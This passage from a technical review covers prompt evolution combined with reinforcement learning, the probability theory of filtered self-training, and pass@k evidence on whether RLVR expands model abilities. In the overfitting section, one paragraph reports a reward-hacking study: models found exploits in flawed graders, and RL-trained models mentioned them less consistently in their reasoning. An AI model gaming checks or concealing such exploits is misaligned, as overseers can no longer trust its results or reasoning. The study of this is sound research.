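Weight training has an advantage when the model follows instructions poorly. In Tiwari and colleagues' mathematics experiment, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 47.2%, and almost all of the gain came from the weights. They attribute this to the unusual starting model, which was poor at following instructions. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, claim more generally that after a weight update, no prompt given to the old model can fully reproduce the new model's behaviour. They call what the prompt can't reproduce "procedural knowledge", meaning skill that nobody can fully put into words. The claim is plausible,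 but they present it as an intuition and did not measure it.

### Evolving prompts and training weights together

Zhang and colleagues combine prompt search and reinforcement learning in a single loop, E-SPL. For each problem, the model makes five attempts under each of three prompts. Reinforcement learning updates the weights using all fifteen attempts, and the program uses the same attempts to rank the prompts. Raw scores from different rounds are not comparable because the weights and problems keep changing, so the program rates each prompt by its wins and losses, as in competitive games. A separate copy of the model, whose weights stay fixed, compares the successes with the failures and edits the best prompt, proposing at most two changes per problem.

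With DeepSeek-V3.1, a model with 671 billion parameters, the success rates on three sets of competition mathematics were as follows, in per cent:

| | HMMT 2025 | BeyondAIME | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.3 | 36.5 | 48.6 |
| Prompt evolution only | 48.6 | 40.0 | 57.3 |
| GRPO only | 50.0 | 38.8 | 56.3 |
| Both together | 52.7 | 45.1 | 60.6 |

On HMMT and AIME, the joint gain is smaller than the sum of the two separate gains, which suggests that prompt evolution and weight training produced partly the same improvements. On BeyondAIME, whose problems are harder than those used for training, the joint gain of 8.6 points exceeds the sum of the separate gains, 3.5 and 2.3. More sampling does not explain this, since GRPO with fifteen attempts per problem reached only 39.2%. Most of these figures come from single runs, but three runs of the joint method on BeyondAIME averaged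 44.8% with little variation. On a search task with a different model, weight training mattered more. Prompt evolution alone reached 34.0%, reinforcement learning alone 44.2%, and the combination 48.6%.

Evolving a prompt once and then training the weights with it works less well than doing both together. When Tiwari and colleagues tried this on two tasks, the model matched ordinary reinforcement learning on both. In their joint method, the skill is split between the weights and the prompt, so testing the weights without the matching prompt would badly underestimate them. On the hard version of HoVer, the jointly trained weights scored 21.2% with their evolved prompt but 11.6% with the original one, which is below the 16.4% of a model trained by reinforcement learning alone.

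A high-scoring prompt does not always help in training either. In *P^2O*, a stronger teacher model wrote prompts that averaged 24.4% on hard development problems, compared with 16.2% for prompts from the model's own reflection. The teacher's prompts did not help more in training, and the paper's explanation is that the model must be able to absorb the behaviour a prompt brings out.

### Overfitted prompts and transfer between models

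Because evolved prompts are ordinary text, people can read what the search found, including its mistakes. One rule that E-SPL found is meant to give the largest number that always divides a certain kind of product. For the product of four consecutive whole numbers, it gives 12 instead of the correct 24. Zhang and colleagues could correct the rule by hand, which nobody can do with a faulty weight update.

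Prompts can also fill up with notes on the training tasks. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) used GEPA on a GPT-5.5 agent that works through a computer terminal. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103, with named lessons for individual tasks, and the score on those tasks rose from 62.5% to 70.8%. On a larger set that included new tasks, the optimised agent scored 54.5% and the original 56.8%. The percentages fit a set of 22 tasks with two attempts at each, in which case the difference is one attempt out of 44. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi also work for a company with a rival optimiser. The task-specific lessons in the prompt are better evidence of overfitting than the drop in score.

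Selection itself exaggerates progress. If k candidates are no better than the original prompt, the best of them will still appear better by roughly

(σ / √n) × √(2 ln k),

where n is the number of validation tasks and σ is the spread of the score differences between tasks. In one of Giummarra and colleagues' HotpotQA runs, n was 100, k was 9 and σ was 18.1 points, so luck alone could produce an apparent gain of about 3.8 points. GEPA's gain on the validation set was 1.3, and on new questions the score fell by 0.8. In the corresponding mathematics run, the formula gives 3.4 points. The validation gain was 6.0, and 4.4 points of it carried over to new problems.

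Prompt search can exploit a flawed filter, just as training can. Biddulph and Carroll built tasks with exploitable scores, including a multiple-choice test that rewarded a wrong answer whenever the question contained a hint pointing to it. GEPA found the exploits, and its prompts usually described them in plain language. Models that learned the same exploits through reinforcement learning mentioned them less consistently in their written reasoning. Removing the exploit instructions from the prompts reduced cheating and improved performance on the intended task. In most of these runs, the optimiser had been told to look for exploits, but a smaller test without that instruction gave results in the same direction.

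Prompts that work well on one model often work on others. Agrawal and colleagues took the prompts that GEPA evolved with Qwen3 8B and gave them unchanged to GPT-4.1 Mini, a stronger model from another company. Its average over the six benchmarks rose from 53.0% to 62.0%. It scored 65.2% with prompts that GEPA evolved on GPT-4.1 Mini itself and 58.7% with MIPROv2's prompts. Anyone with a small open model can therefore get some of the gains of prompt search on a closed model while making few calls to it.

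## What does a round of selection do to a model's probabilities?

Training on filtered samples changes a model's distribution of answers to a given prompt, whereas prompt search does not. For a single problem, we can derive the ideal change with a little algebra.

### A perfect filter

Let p(y) be the model's probability of writing answer y, including any reasoning, and let s be its success rate, the total probability of all correct answers. A perfect filter keeps every correct sample and discards the rest. If training then reproduces the distribution of the remaining samples exactly, the new probabilities are

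q(y) = p(y) / s for a correct answer, and 0 for a wrong one.

This is the old distribution conditioned on success, which is also the target in ReST-EM's expectation step. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra 6% of the time and by trial and error 2% of the time, and otherwise fails. The success rate s is then 8%, and after the round the model uses algebra 75% of the time and trial and error 25%. The round removes the failures but keeps the 3:1 ratio between the two methods.

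Every correct answer becomes 1/s times as probable, so the divergence of the new distribution from the old one is

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) log(q(y) / p(y)) = Σ q(y) log(1/s) = −log s.

*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same result for any sampler that rejects outputs until one meets a constraint. With base-2 logarithms, a success rate of one half gives a divergence of 1 bit, and a rate of one in a million gives about 20 bits. No smaller divergence would make the model succeed every time, because any distribution u that contains only correct answers satisfies KL(u ‖ p) = KL(u ‖ q) − log s, and KL(u ‖ q) is never negative. *RL's Razor* (2025) proves this as a lemma about rejection sampling. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) shows that rejection-sampling fine-tuning also has q as its target, because it minimises the divergence between q and the trained model.

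In theory, then, one round is enough, since the new model always succeeds. Wu and colleagues point out that the ideal round also cannot lower pass@k for any k. Yet GPT-J needed 16 rounds to learn addition, and some trained models fail on problems that their starting models could solve. These results must come from factors the formula leaves out, including filter errors, limited sampling and training's effect on other problems.

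### A filter that makes mistakes

Suppose the filter accepts right answers at rate a = 0.9 and wrong ones at rate b = 0.1, and the model's success rate is 1%. Of 1,000 samples, 10 are right and 990 are wrong. The filter accepts 9 of the right ones and 99 of the wrong ones, so 9 of the 108 accepted samples are right. If training reproduces this mixture, the new success rate is 8.3%.

In general, the new success rate is s′ = sa / (sa + (1 − s)b). Dividing s′ by 1 − s′ gives a simpler rule for the odds:

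s′ / (1 − s′) = (a / b) × s / (1 − s).

Each round multiplies the odds of success by a/b, which is 9 in this example. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, proves the rule for a single check using Bayes' rule. Repeated rounds give:

| Round | Odds of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 : 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 9 : 99 | 8.3% |
| 2 | 81 : 99 | 45% |
| 3 | 729 : 99 | 88% |

Most of the first round's training data is wrong, but the round still helps because a larger share of the data is correct than in the model's usual output. If the filter accepts correct and incorrect answers at the same rate, the success rate stays the same, and if it accepts correct answers at a lower rate than incorrect ones, the success rate falls. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds the same threshold for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

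Selection can make answers more varied before it makes them less varied. If a model gives one right answer 10% of the time and one wrong answer 90% of the time, a round with this filter produces an even split, and the next round makes the right answer 90% likely. Wu and colleagues give a similar example.

### A wrong answer that always passes

The table assumes that all wrong answers have the same chance of passing in every round. Real filters tend to accept the same wrong answers repeatedly, so *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives each candidate answer its own acceptance probability. If answer y passes with probability v(y), its probability after t ideal rounds is proportional to p(y) × v(y)^t. After many rounds, the answers with the highest v have nearly all the probability, whether or not they are right.

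Suppose the right answer and one wrong answer each start with a probability of 1%. The filter accepts the right answer 90% of the time, this wrong answer every time, and each of the remaining wrong answers 10% of the time. This wrong answer might always pass because it contains a keyword that the filter rewards, an example that *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) mentions.

| Round | Right answer | Always-accepted wrong answer | Other wrong answers |
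|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 8.5% | 83.8% |
| 2 | 29.0% | 35.8% | 35.1% |
| 3 | 39.9% | 54.7% | 5.4% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 74.1% | under 0.1% |
| 20 | 10.8% | 89.2% | under 0.1% |

At the start, this filter accepts 10.9% of the model's wrong answers, so a test of its average error rate would barely distinguish it from the earlier filter. By the third round it accepts 92% of them, because most of the remaining wrong answers are the kind it cannot detect. Accuracy then begins to fall, because the filter accepts only 90% of right answers. If it never rejected a right answer, the right answer and the undetectable wrong one would stay equally common, and accuracy would level off at 50%. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) describes the loop as removing the errors a verifier can detect and keeping the ones it cannot.

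### Problems with too few successes to sample

The conditioning formula works for any success rate s above zero, but a real loop has to find a correct sample first. With n independent tries at a problem, the probability of getting no correct sample is (1 − s)^n. If s is 1 in 100,000 and the loop makes 64 tries, this is about 99.94%, so only about one such problem in 1,560 would yield a correct solution in that round. An even chance of finding one takes about 69,000 tries, and a 95% chance takes about 300,000. The ideal update for this problem has a divergence of less than 17 bits, so the obstacle is the number of samples needed rather than the size of the change.

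An imperfect filter makes rare successes even harder to use. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 0.1% of wrong ones. In 64 tries at one problem, the chance of accepting at least one wrong answer is about 6%, nearly 100 times the chance of finding a right one. With 6,400 tries, the chance of finding a right answer rises to 6%, but the filter is almost certain to accept a wrong one. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) warns that more sampling on very hard problems makes false solutions more likely to survive into the training data.

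### The zero-probability argument

Wu and colleagues state the sampling limit as a theorem. If the starting model gives a correct answer a probability of exactly zero, no sample will contain it, so RLVR has nothing to reinforce and the probability stays at zero. The conditioning formula gives the same result, since zero divided by s is still zero. By this argument, selection can only redistribute probability among the answers a model can already give.

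The usual objection is that the theorem rules out almost nothing, because a softmax, the function that produces a model's token probabilities, never outputs an exact zero. Wu and colleagues accept this, so they also treat an answer as practically absent if its probability is below a cutoff, such as 1 in 10,000.

The cutoff makes sense for a problem's total success rate but not for individual texts. A 500-token solution whose tokens each had a 90% chance has a probability of about 10⁻²³, yet the model may solve the problem most of the time by writing one of many similar solutions. Practical reach avoids this difficulty because it counts any correct answer. Experiments must then determine whether selection can extend a model's reach.

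### Shared weights

The main gap in the argument is that it treats each problem separately. By the formulas above, a problem that yields no correct samples cannot improve. But a network uses the same weights for every problem, so training on one changes its behaviour on others. Suppose a small training step raises the log-probability of answer y to problem x. To a first approximation, the same step changes the log-probability of answer y′ to problem x′ by

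η × ∇log p(y | x) · ∇log p(y′ | x′),

where η is the size of the step and each ∇ is the direction in which changing the weights raises that log-probability fastest. If the two directions are similar, practice on x improves x′. If they are opposed, it makes x′ worse.

In an extreme case, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on a single problem each (*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*). Training on one such problem raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score as training on 1,209 problems. In another run, the model mastered its only problem, about wind pressure on a sail, within 100 steps. Its average score on six benchmarks then rose another 3.4 points by step 1,540.

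These gains probably reflect greater reliability more than an ability to solve new problems. The researchers attribute part of the improvement from some examples to better answer formatting. Rewarding varied output, without checking any answers, raised the MATH500 score by 27.4 points. Transfer was also limited in *Mirage or Method?* (2025), where training on a single logic puzzle improved performance on similar puzzles but not on other types.

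*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how training on single steps could help a model solve longer problems, because the same weights handle both. The researchers trained models on single operations in artificial algebra systems and tested them on chains of two to five operations. If each step succeeds independently with probability 0.3, a five-step chain succeeds with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. If training raises the probability per step to 0.7, the chain's probability rises to 16.8%, even though the model never trained on a five-step problem. In the experiments, success on the chains correlated strongly with the product of the success rates for the separate steps, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.96.

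At a success rate of 0.24%, a thousand samples would probably include a solution, so the five-step example extends the model's reach only modestly. For a ten-step chain, the same improvement per step raises the success rate from about 6 in a million to 2.8%, and the chance of at least one success in 64 tries from 0.04% to 84%. The loop would almost never have found a ten-step solution to learn from, but the improvement did not depend on finding one. Shared weights can also do harm. The same researchers found that training for a higher average score lowered performance on some individual problems.

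### Sharpening and coverage

Sharpening raises the probability of answers that a model already sometimes produces, without adding new ones. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) develops a mathematical theory of sharpening without an outside filter. Each answer's score is the probability that the starting model gives to the whole text. The goal is a model that almost always gives y\*(x), the starting model's most probable complete answer to prompt x.

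Choosing the most probable token at each step can miss the most probable answer. Suppose an answer begins with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. Ten equally likely continuations follow A, but only one follows B. Choosing token by token leads to A and an answer with probability 0.06, while the answer that begins with B has probability 0.4. The model can easily compute the probability of a given answer, but finding the most probable one may take a lot of search. This difference is one source of the generation-verification gap.

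The method samples N answers to each of n prompts, keeps the most probable answer to each prompt, and fine-tunes the model on these. Its cost depends on the coverage coefficient,

C = the average over prompts of 1 / p(y\*(x) | x).

For one prompt, 1/p is the expected number of samples needed to see the answer once. If p is 0.5 for half the prompts and 0.001 for the other half, C is (2 + 1,000)/2 = 501, and nearly all of that comes from the prompts where p is 0.001.

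Huang and colleagues prove that a total number of samples n × N of order

C × log(|Π| / ρ) × log(1/δ) / (δε²)

is enough. With that many samples, the trained model gives y\*(x) with probability at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of prompts. The guarantee itself holds with probability at least 1 − ρ. Here |Π| is the number of models that training can choose from, and the theorem assumes that one of them matches the distribution of selected answers exactly. A companion result shows that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and reads their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows almost in proportion to C.

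The theorem has the same dependence on 1/p as the sampling limit, but y\*(x), the model's most probable answer, may be wrong, in which case successful sharpening makes the model give that wrong answer more often. In tests with 50 samples per prompt, sharpening improved the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi3.5-Mini by 19% on MATH and by 2% on GSM8K, compared with choosing the most probable token at each step. The researchers reported the best checkpoint from each training run, which somewhat inflates the results. When they selected answers without training, larger values of N sometimes lowered accuracy, in some cases because the most probable answers were too short to contain the necessary reasoning.

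Huang and colleagues also prove that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can avoid the dependence on coverage. They use a simple model whose scores depend linearly on d known features of each answer. The number of samples needed for exploration grows only as a power of d, while sampling and filtering can need exponentially many. Because all the answers share a few parameters, each sample gives information about answers that haven't been sampled. This is a mathematical version of the shared-weights argument, though real networks are far more complex.

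### The free-energy account

Li and Liu describe fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with one formula borrowed from physics. They assign each answer an energy, which is lower for answers that the training signal favours. In reinforcement learning, the energy is the reward R(y) with its sign reversed. Training then minimises the "free energy",

average energy under q + β × KL(q ‖ p),

where β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best distribution is proportional to p(y) × exp(R(y)/β). If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the odds of success are multiplied by e^(1/β), which is the same update as one round with a filter whose a/b equals e^(1/β). The 0.9 and 0.1 filter corresponds to a β of about 0.46.

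The formula shows how reweighting alone could look like a new ability suddenly appearing. If a model's success rate on a problem is 1 in 100,000, the ideal rate after training is 0.15% when β is 0.2, 18% when β is 0.1 and 99.98% when β is 0.05. Li and Liu call a gain "elicitation" if the starting model could already produce the behaviour within a practical budget, and "creation" if training changed what the model can practically reach. Fine-tuning on solutions found by search could count as creation, while reinforcement learning that stays close to the starting model may only elicit existing behaviour.

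Li and Liu compare a model's behaviours to a landscape. Common behaviours lie in "basins" and rare ones in "tails", and reweighting can strengthen both. Other behaviours lie behind "barriers", because reaching them takes a series of unlikely steps. Li and Liu argue that crossing a barrier requires a different way of generating attempts, such as search, tools or rewards for intermediate steps. In a ten-step chain with a 0.3 chance of success per step, an unaided model needs on average about 170,000 complete attempts to succeed once. If a filter can check each step and the program can retry failed steps, the average falls to about 33 single-step attempts.

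Without such a check, however, a barrier is hard to distinguish from a very thin tail, because the model has a tiny but positive chance of success in both cases. Li and Liu acknowledge that accessible behaviour is a diagnostic concept with no unique measure. Their account also fits poorly with the gains from shared weights. Training on single steps could make the ten-step chain accessible, which meets their definition of creation. Yet this needs no search, tools or outside information beyond the filter's output, and a formula that reweights the answers to each prompt separately cannot predict it.

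## Does the trained model solve problems its starting model could not?

In most tests so far, a model trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) solves many more problems on the first attempt than its starting model, but slightly fewer when both get hundreds or thousands of attempts. It also solves a few problems that the starting model missed every time. Researchers disagree about how many of those gains are real and whether pass@k is the right way to detect them.

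### Where the curves cross

The dispute goes back to the pass@k curves that Yue and colleagues published in April 2025. For mathematics, they compared LLaMA-3.1-8B and three Qwen2.5 models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, with versions that other researchers had trained with GRPO. Both models in a pair received the same prompt, without worked examples, and made up to 1,024 attempts per problem. On all six benchmarks, the trained model scored higher with one attempt, but the starting model overtook it after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of 272 university-level problems, the largest starting model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. The curves for programming problems and for mathematics problems with images were similar.

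To see how the crossing develops, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those and on 821 others. The scores are in per cent:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
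| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on new problems rose by 3.2 points while pass@256 fell by 4.4. Pass@256 also fell on the training problems, so poor transfer to new problems cannot fully explain the drop.

On the 30 competition math problems of AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter starting model solved 23. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the starting model had also solved. In one range of problems from a programming benchmark, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved.

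Yue and colleagues also tested whether the starting model could plausibly have written the trained model's solutions. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to the text's tokens. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the starting model, similar to that of the starting model's own more typical solutions. They conclude that the trained model's reasoning was already in the starting model's distribution. This evidence is weak because it comes from only two problems, with 16 solutions each. Perplexity also averages over tokens, so it can hide a single unlikely step. If a 1,000-token solution contains one crucial token with a probability of 1 in 10,000, that token raises the perplexity of the whole text by less than 1%.

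Yue and colleagues suggest that the starting model limits the search because nearly all attempts in training resemble what it already writes, and most that differ fail and become even less probable. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) adds that the problems that most need new reasoning, those just beyond a model's ability, provide no reward to learn from.

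### ProRL and the case for expansion

The main counterexample is ProRL (2025), in which Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for thousands of steps on a varied set of tasks. ProRL keeps GRPO's penalty for moving away from a reference model but periodically replaces the reference, so the model can keep changing. It also skips problems on which every attempt gets the same score. According to Strozzi's summary in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), the trained model had a higher pass@k than the starting model at every k and solved problems the starting model never did, including graph-colouring puzzles larger than those in its training.

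Wu and colleagues tested two ProRL models and several others with much larger sampling budgets. They sorted every question into one of four groups: kept (both models solve it at least once), gained (only the trained model does), lost (only the starting model does) and neither. An average score doesn't show how many questions were gained or lost. On one set of 50 language questions, a 7-billion-parameter model and its trained version each solved 12, with 10 kept, 2 gained and 2 lost.

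Most of the comparisons used between 1,024 and 8,192 attempts per question. The last row covers only mathematics, with 256 attempts.

| Trained model | Kept | Gained | Lost | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
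| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. Some of these gains and losses are due to chance. If a model's success rate on a question is 1 in 8,192, it has about a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 8,192 attempts, so two runs of the same model would disagree on many such questions. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, and ProRL-1.5B-v2 lost 175 questions and gained 48.

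That ratio of 3.6 to 1 still makes the training look worse than it was, because the starting model solved 2,563 questions and missed 841, so there were about three times as many to lose as to gain. ProRL-1.5B-v2 lost 6.8% of the questions its starting model solved and gained 5.7% of the questions its starting model missed. Of the 48 questions gained, 39 were outside mathematics.

The totals exclude Wu and colleagues' separate tests on Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles used in ProRL's training. Given more attempts, the starting model caught up with the trained model on nine types of puzzle and overtook it on three others. The nine include the hard graph-colouring puzzles described earlier, all of which both models solved when given 2,048 attempts. One of the three was counting the legs of a group of animals, where the trained model scored 28% and the starting model 4% with one attempt,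 but 30% and 40% with 1,024.

On three more problem types, ProRL-1.5B-v1 kept its lead up to the largest budget tested: graph colouring with 20 points, a one-dimensional pattern puzzle and a planning task. The graph colouring result fits the claim about larger puzzles. Wu and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Training may have made several partly reliable skills reliable enough to combine, much as in the ten-step chains of the previous section. Or it may have taught the model to write answers in the form the checker accepts.

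Format affected the raw scores. ProRL had been trained on this collection and mostly used the expected format, while its starting model often did not. Asked for the prime factors of 561, the starting model might write "561 = 3 × 11 × 17" when the checker accepted only "3 × 11 × 17". Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and cleaned up such answers before comparing the models, so formatting is less likely to explain the three remaining leads.

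The balance between problems gained and lost can also change during training. Wu and colleagues followed another 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps of DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On a set of olympiad problems, the model had gained 13 and lost 22 after 30 steps, and had gained 5 and lost 61 by step 300. On two harder benchmarks, some intermediate versions had gained more problems than they had lost, but the final versions had not, so a study that tested only the final versions would miss those gains.

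### Learning from solutions the model did not write

A model might fail to learn to solve new problems because they are too hard for a network of its size. To check this, Wu and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems. One learned from its own attempts using DAPO, while the other learned to imitate solutions supplied with the data, a method called supervised fine-tuning.

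With 256 attempts per problem, the fine-tuned copy solved 49 olympiad problems that the starting model did not, and failed 25 that the starting model solved. The DAPO copy gained 25 and lost 61. On Minerva, the DAPO copy solved more problems than the fine-tuned copy with one attempt (40.8% against 36.0%) but fewer with 256 (55.1% against 66.9%). The starting model could therefore learn to solve more problems than DAPO taught it to. However, the fine-tuned copy's gains are not an example of self-training, because the supplied solutions added outside information.

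Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) built the *MATH-Beyond* benchmark to measure only the gains. They started with about 54,000 school-level competition problems and kept those with whole-number answers. They then removed problems that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model could solve in 16 attempts, and problems whose listed answer neither of two stronger models could reproduce. They ran several small open models 1,024 times on each remaining problem. Each starting model's test set contains the problems that model failed on every attempt, and the "expansion rate" is the share of these that its trained version solves in 1,024 attempts.

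| Trained model | Method | Problems the starting model failed | Expansion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 5.2% |
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 7.8% |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 9.6% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | Reinforcement learning | 99 | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Distillation | 112 | 58.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 116 | 66.4% |

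Distillation trains a model on the written reasoning of a stronger teacher. Mayilvahanan and colleagues warn that distilled models and models trained by reinforcement learning are not directly comparable, because their starting models and training differ. The reinforcement learning runs all began from models that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so they already had some of the benefit of distillation before the test began. Yue and colleagues made a closer comparison by starting both methods from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Again, the distilled version had a clearly higher pass@k than the starting model at every k tested, while the version trained by reinforcement learning did not.

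The small rates in the table may also be slightly too high. A model that solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row, which puts the problem in the test. It then has a 40% chance of solving the problem in a second run of 1,024 attempts, without any training. Part of a 5% or 10% expansion rate could come from such problems. The best check is to run the starting model again on the problems it failed and subtract its score. Chance is a less likely explanation for Skywork's 21%. Its developers sampled at a higher temperature and adjusted the training to keep the outputs varied, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect that this let the model explore more.

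### Getting the same answers without the training

If RLVR mainly makes existing answers more probable, other methods that do so should produce similar scores. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this without any training or answer key. Their method aims to sample each complete answer in proportion to the fourth power of its original probability, so an answer twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. Computing this for every possible text is infeasible, so the method approximates it. It generates the answer in blocks. After each block, it repeatedly picks a random point in the text so far, rewrites everything after that point, and keeps or rejects the new version by a rule that favours texts to which the model assigns higher probability.

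The table gives single-answer accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in per cent. GRPO trained only on mathematics.

| | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| After GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Lowering the starting model's temperature, which favours probable tokens at each step, produced two-thirds of GRPO's gain on MATH500. Power sampling came close to GRPO on MATH500 and beat it on programming, but generated about nine times as many tokens. With many samples per problem, power sampling also matched the starting model's pass@k, while GRPO levelled off lower. Gains of this size therefore don't require new abilities. GRPO may still work differently, since two methods can reach similar scores by solving different problems.

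Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning*, studied a small Qwen model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. The features that GRPO strengthened mostly concerned layout, such as breaks between steps and the symbols around formulas. When the researchers artificially strengthened the same features in the starting model, its accuracy under a strict grader, which required the answer in a particular wrapper, rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model. Accuracy with the wrapper ignored changed much less. A further 2,000 steps of training raised this second measure from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training also improved the reasoning itself.

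Du and colleagues collected 29 school problems that a related mathematics model got wrong before training and right afterward. The starting model solved 60% of them within 4 samples, 91% within 16 and all 29 within 64. The researchers had chosen these problems because the starting model failed a single attempt at each, using its most probable token at every step, but one random sample from that model was already correct 23.5% of the time. Calling a problem "newly solvable" after one failed attempt would therefore be misleading. The result provides little information about problems that remain unsolved after thousands of attempts.

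The same pattern appears in self-training without reinforcement learning. Strozzi used a STaR loop to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write short text-editing programs from two examples of input and output. An exact checker ran each program on further, hidden examples, and no larger model took part. After two rounds, the scores on 200 easier and 200 harder tasks were as follows, in per cent:

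| | Easier, pass@8 | Easier, pass@64 | Harder, pass@8 | Harder, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.0 | 68.0 | 38.0 | 57.5 |
| After two rounds | 53.0 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 52.5 |

Strozzi repeated the training four times, and the starting model was ahead at 64 samples every time, on both sets of tasks. The study is small, using one compressed model on a single graphics card and one artificial programming language. Strozzi also acknowledges that expansion was unlikely in this setting, because the loop trained only on what the checker accepted and did nothing to encourage unusual attempts.

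### How lucky guesses inflate pass@k

Pass@k doesn't measure the reasoning behind an answer. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would have a 12% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 128 attempts, a 64% chance in 1,024, and a nearly 100% chance in 8,192. Language models don't guess uniformly, but a model that reasons badly and gives many different answers has many chances to be right by accident.

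Lucky guesses could favour the starting model. RLVR makes a model's final answers less varied, so the trained model makes fewer distinct guesses on problems that neither model understands. In Wu and colleagues' tests with 8,192 attempts, the starting model solved 28 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems and ProRL-1.5B-v1 solved 25. A few lucky guesses could account for the difference.

Weak tests have the same effect on code. In Strozzi's experiment, the starting model wrote at least one program in 64 samples that fitted the two visible examples on 79.0% of the easier tasks, but it wrote one that also fitted the hidden examples on only 68.0%. A benchmark with just the two visible tests would have overstated pass@64 by 11 points.

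Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that this flaw explains the crossing curves. Their alternative measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct. If a model makes 1,000 attempts and gets three right answers, all from faulty reasoning, it passes under pass@k but fails under CoT-Pass@K. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged the reasoning, and the researchers checked its reliability by hand. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with DAPO. The starting model caught up on pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every k up to 1,024.

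They also explain why a reward for right answers would improve reasoning that nobody checks. Let c be the share of attempts with sound reasoning. Suppose that sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability a, and faulty reasoning with a lower probability b. The average score is then μ = ca + (1 − c)b. In a large group of attempts, the average GRPO advantages are

sound reasoning: (1 − c)(a − b)/σ
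faulty reasoning: −c(a − b)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. If c is 0.2, a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, then μ is 0.26, σ is about 0.44, and the average advantages are +1.46 and −0.36. Sound reasoning becomes more probable even though some faulty attempts also earn a reward.

The theorem supports the claim that training makes a model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve more than the claim that it lets the model solve new ones, because if c is zero there is no sound reasoning to reinforce. Like the formulas in the previous section, it treats each problem separately, so it does not rule out the model getting worse on some problems.

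Several results suggest that guessing cannot explain the whole crossing. Yue and colleagues removed the AIME problems that a model could sometimes answer without reasoning, and the curves for the remaining 18 of 30 looked much the same. They also read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. Of the problems they could judge, the starting model had at least one sound solution to five of six, and the trained model to four of six. The curves also cross on programming problems, where a wrong program is unlikely to pass every test, and in Strozzi's experiment, where the hidden examples removed most accidental successes.

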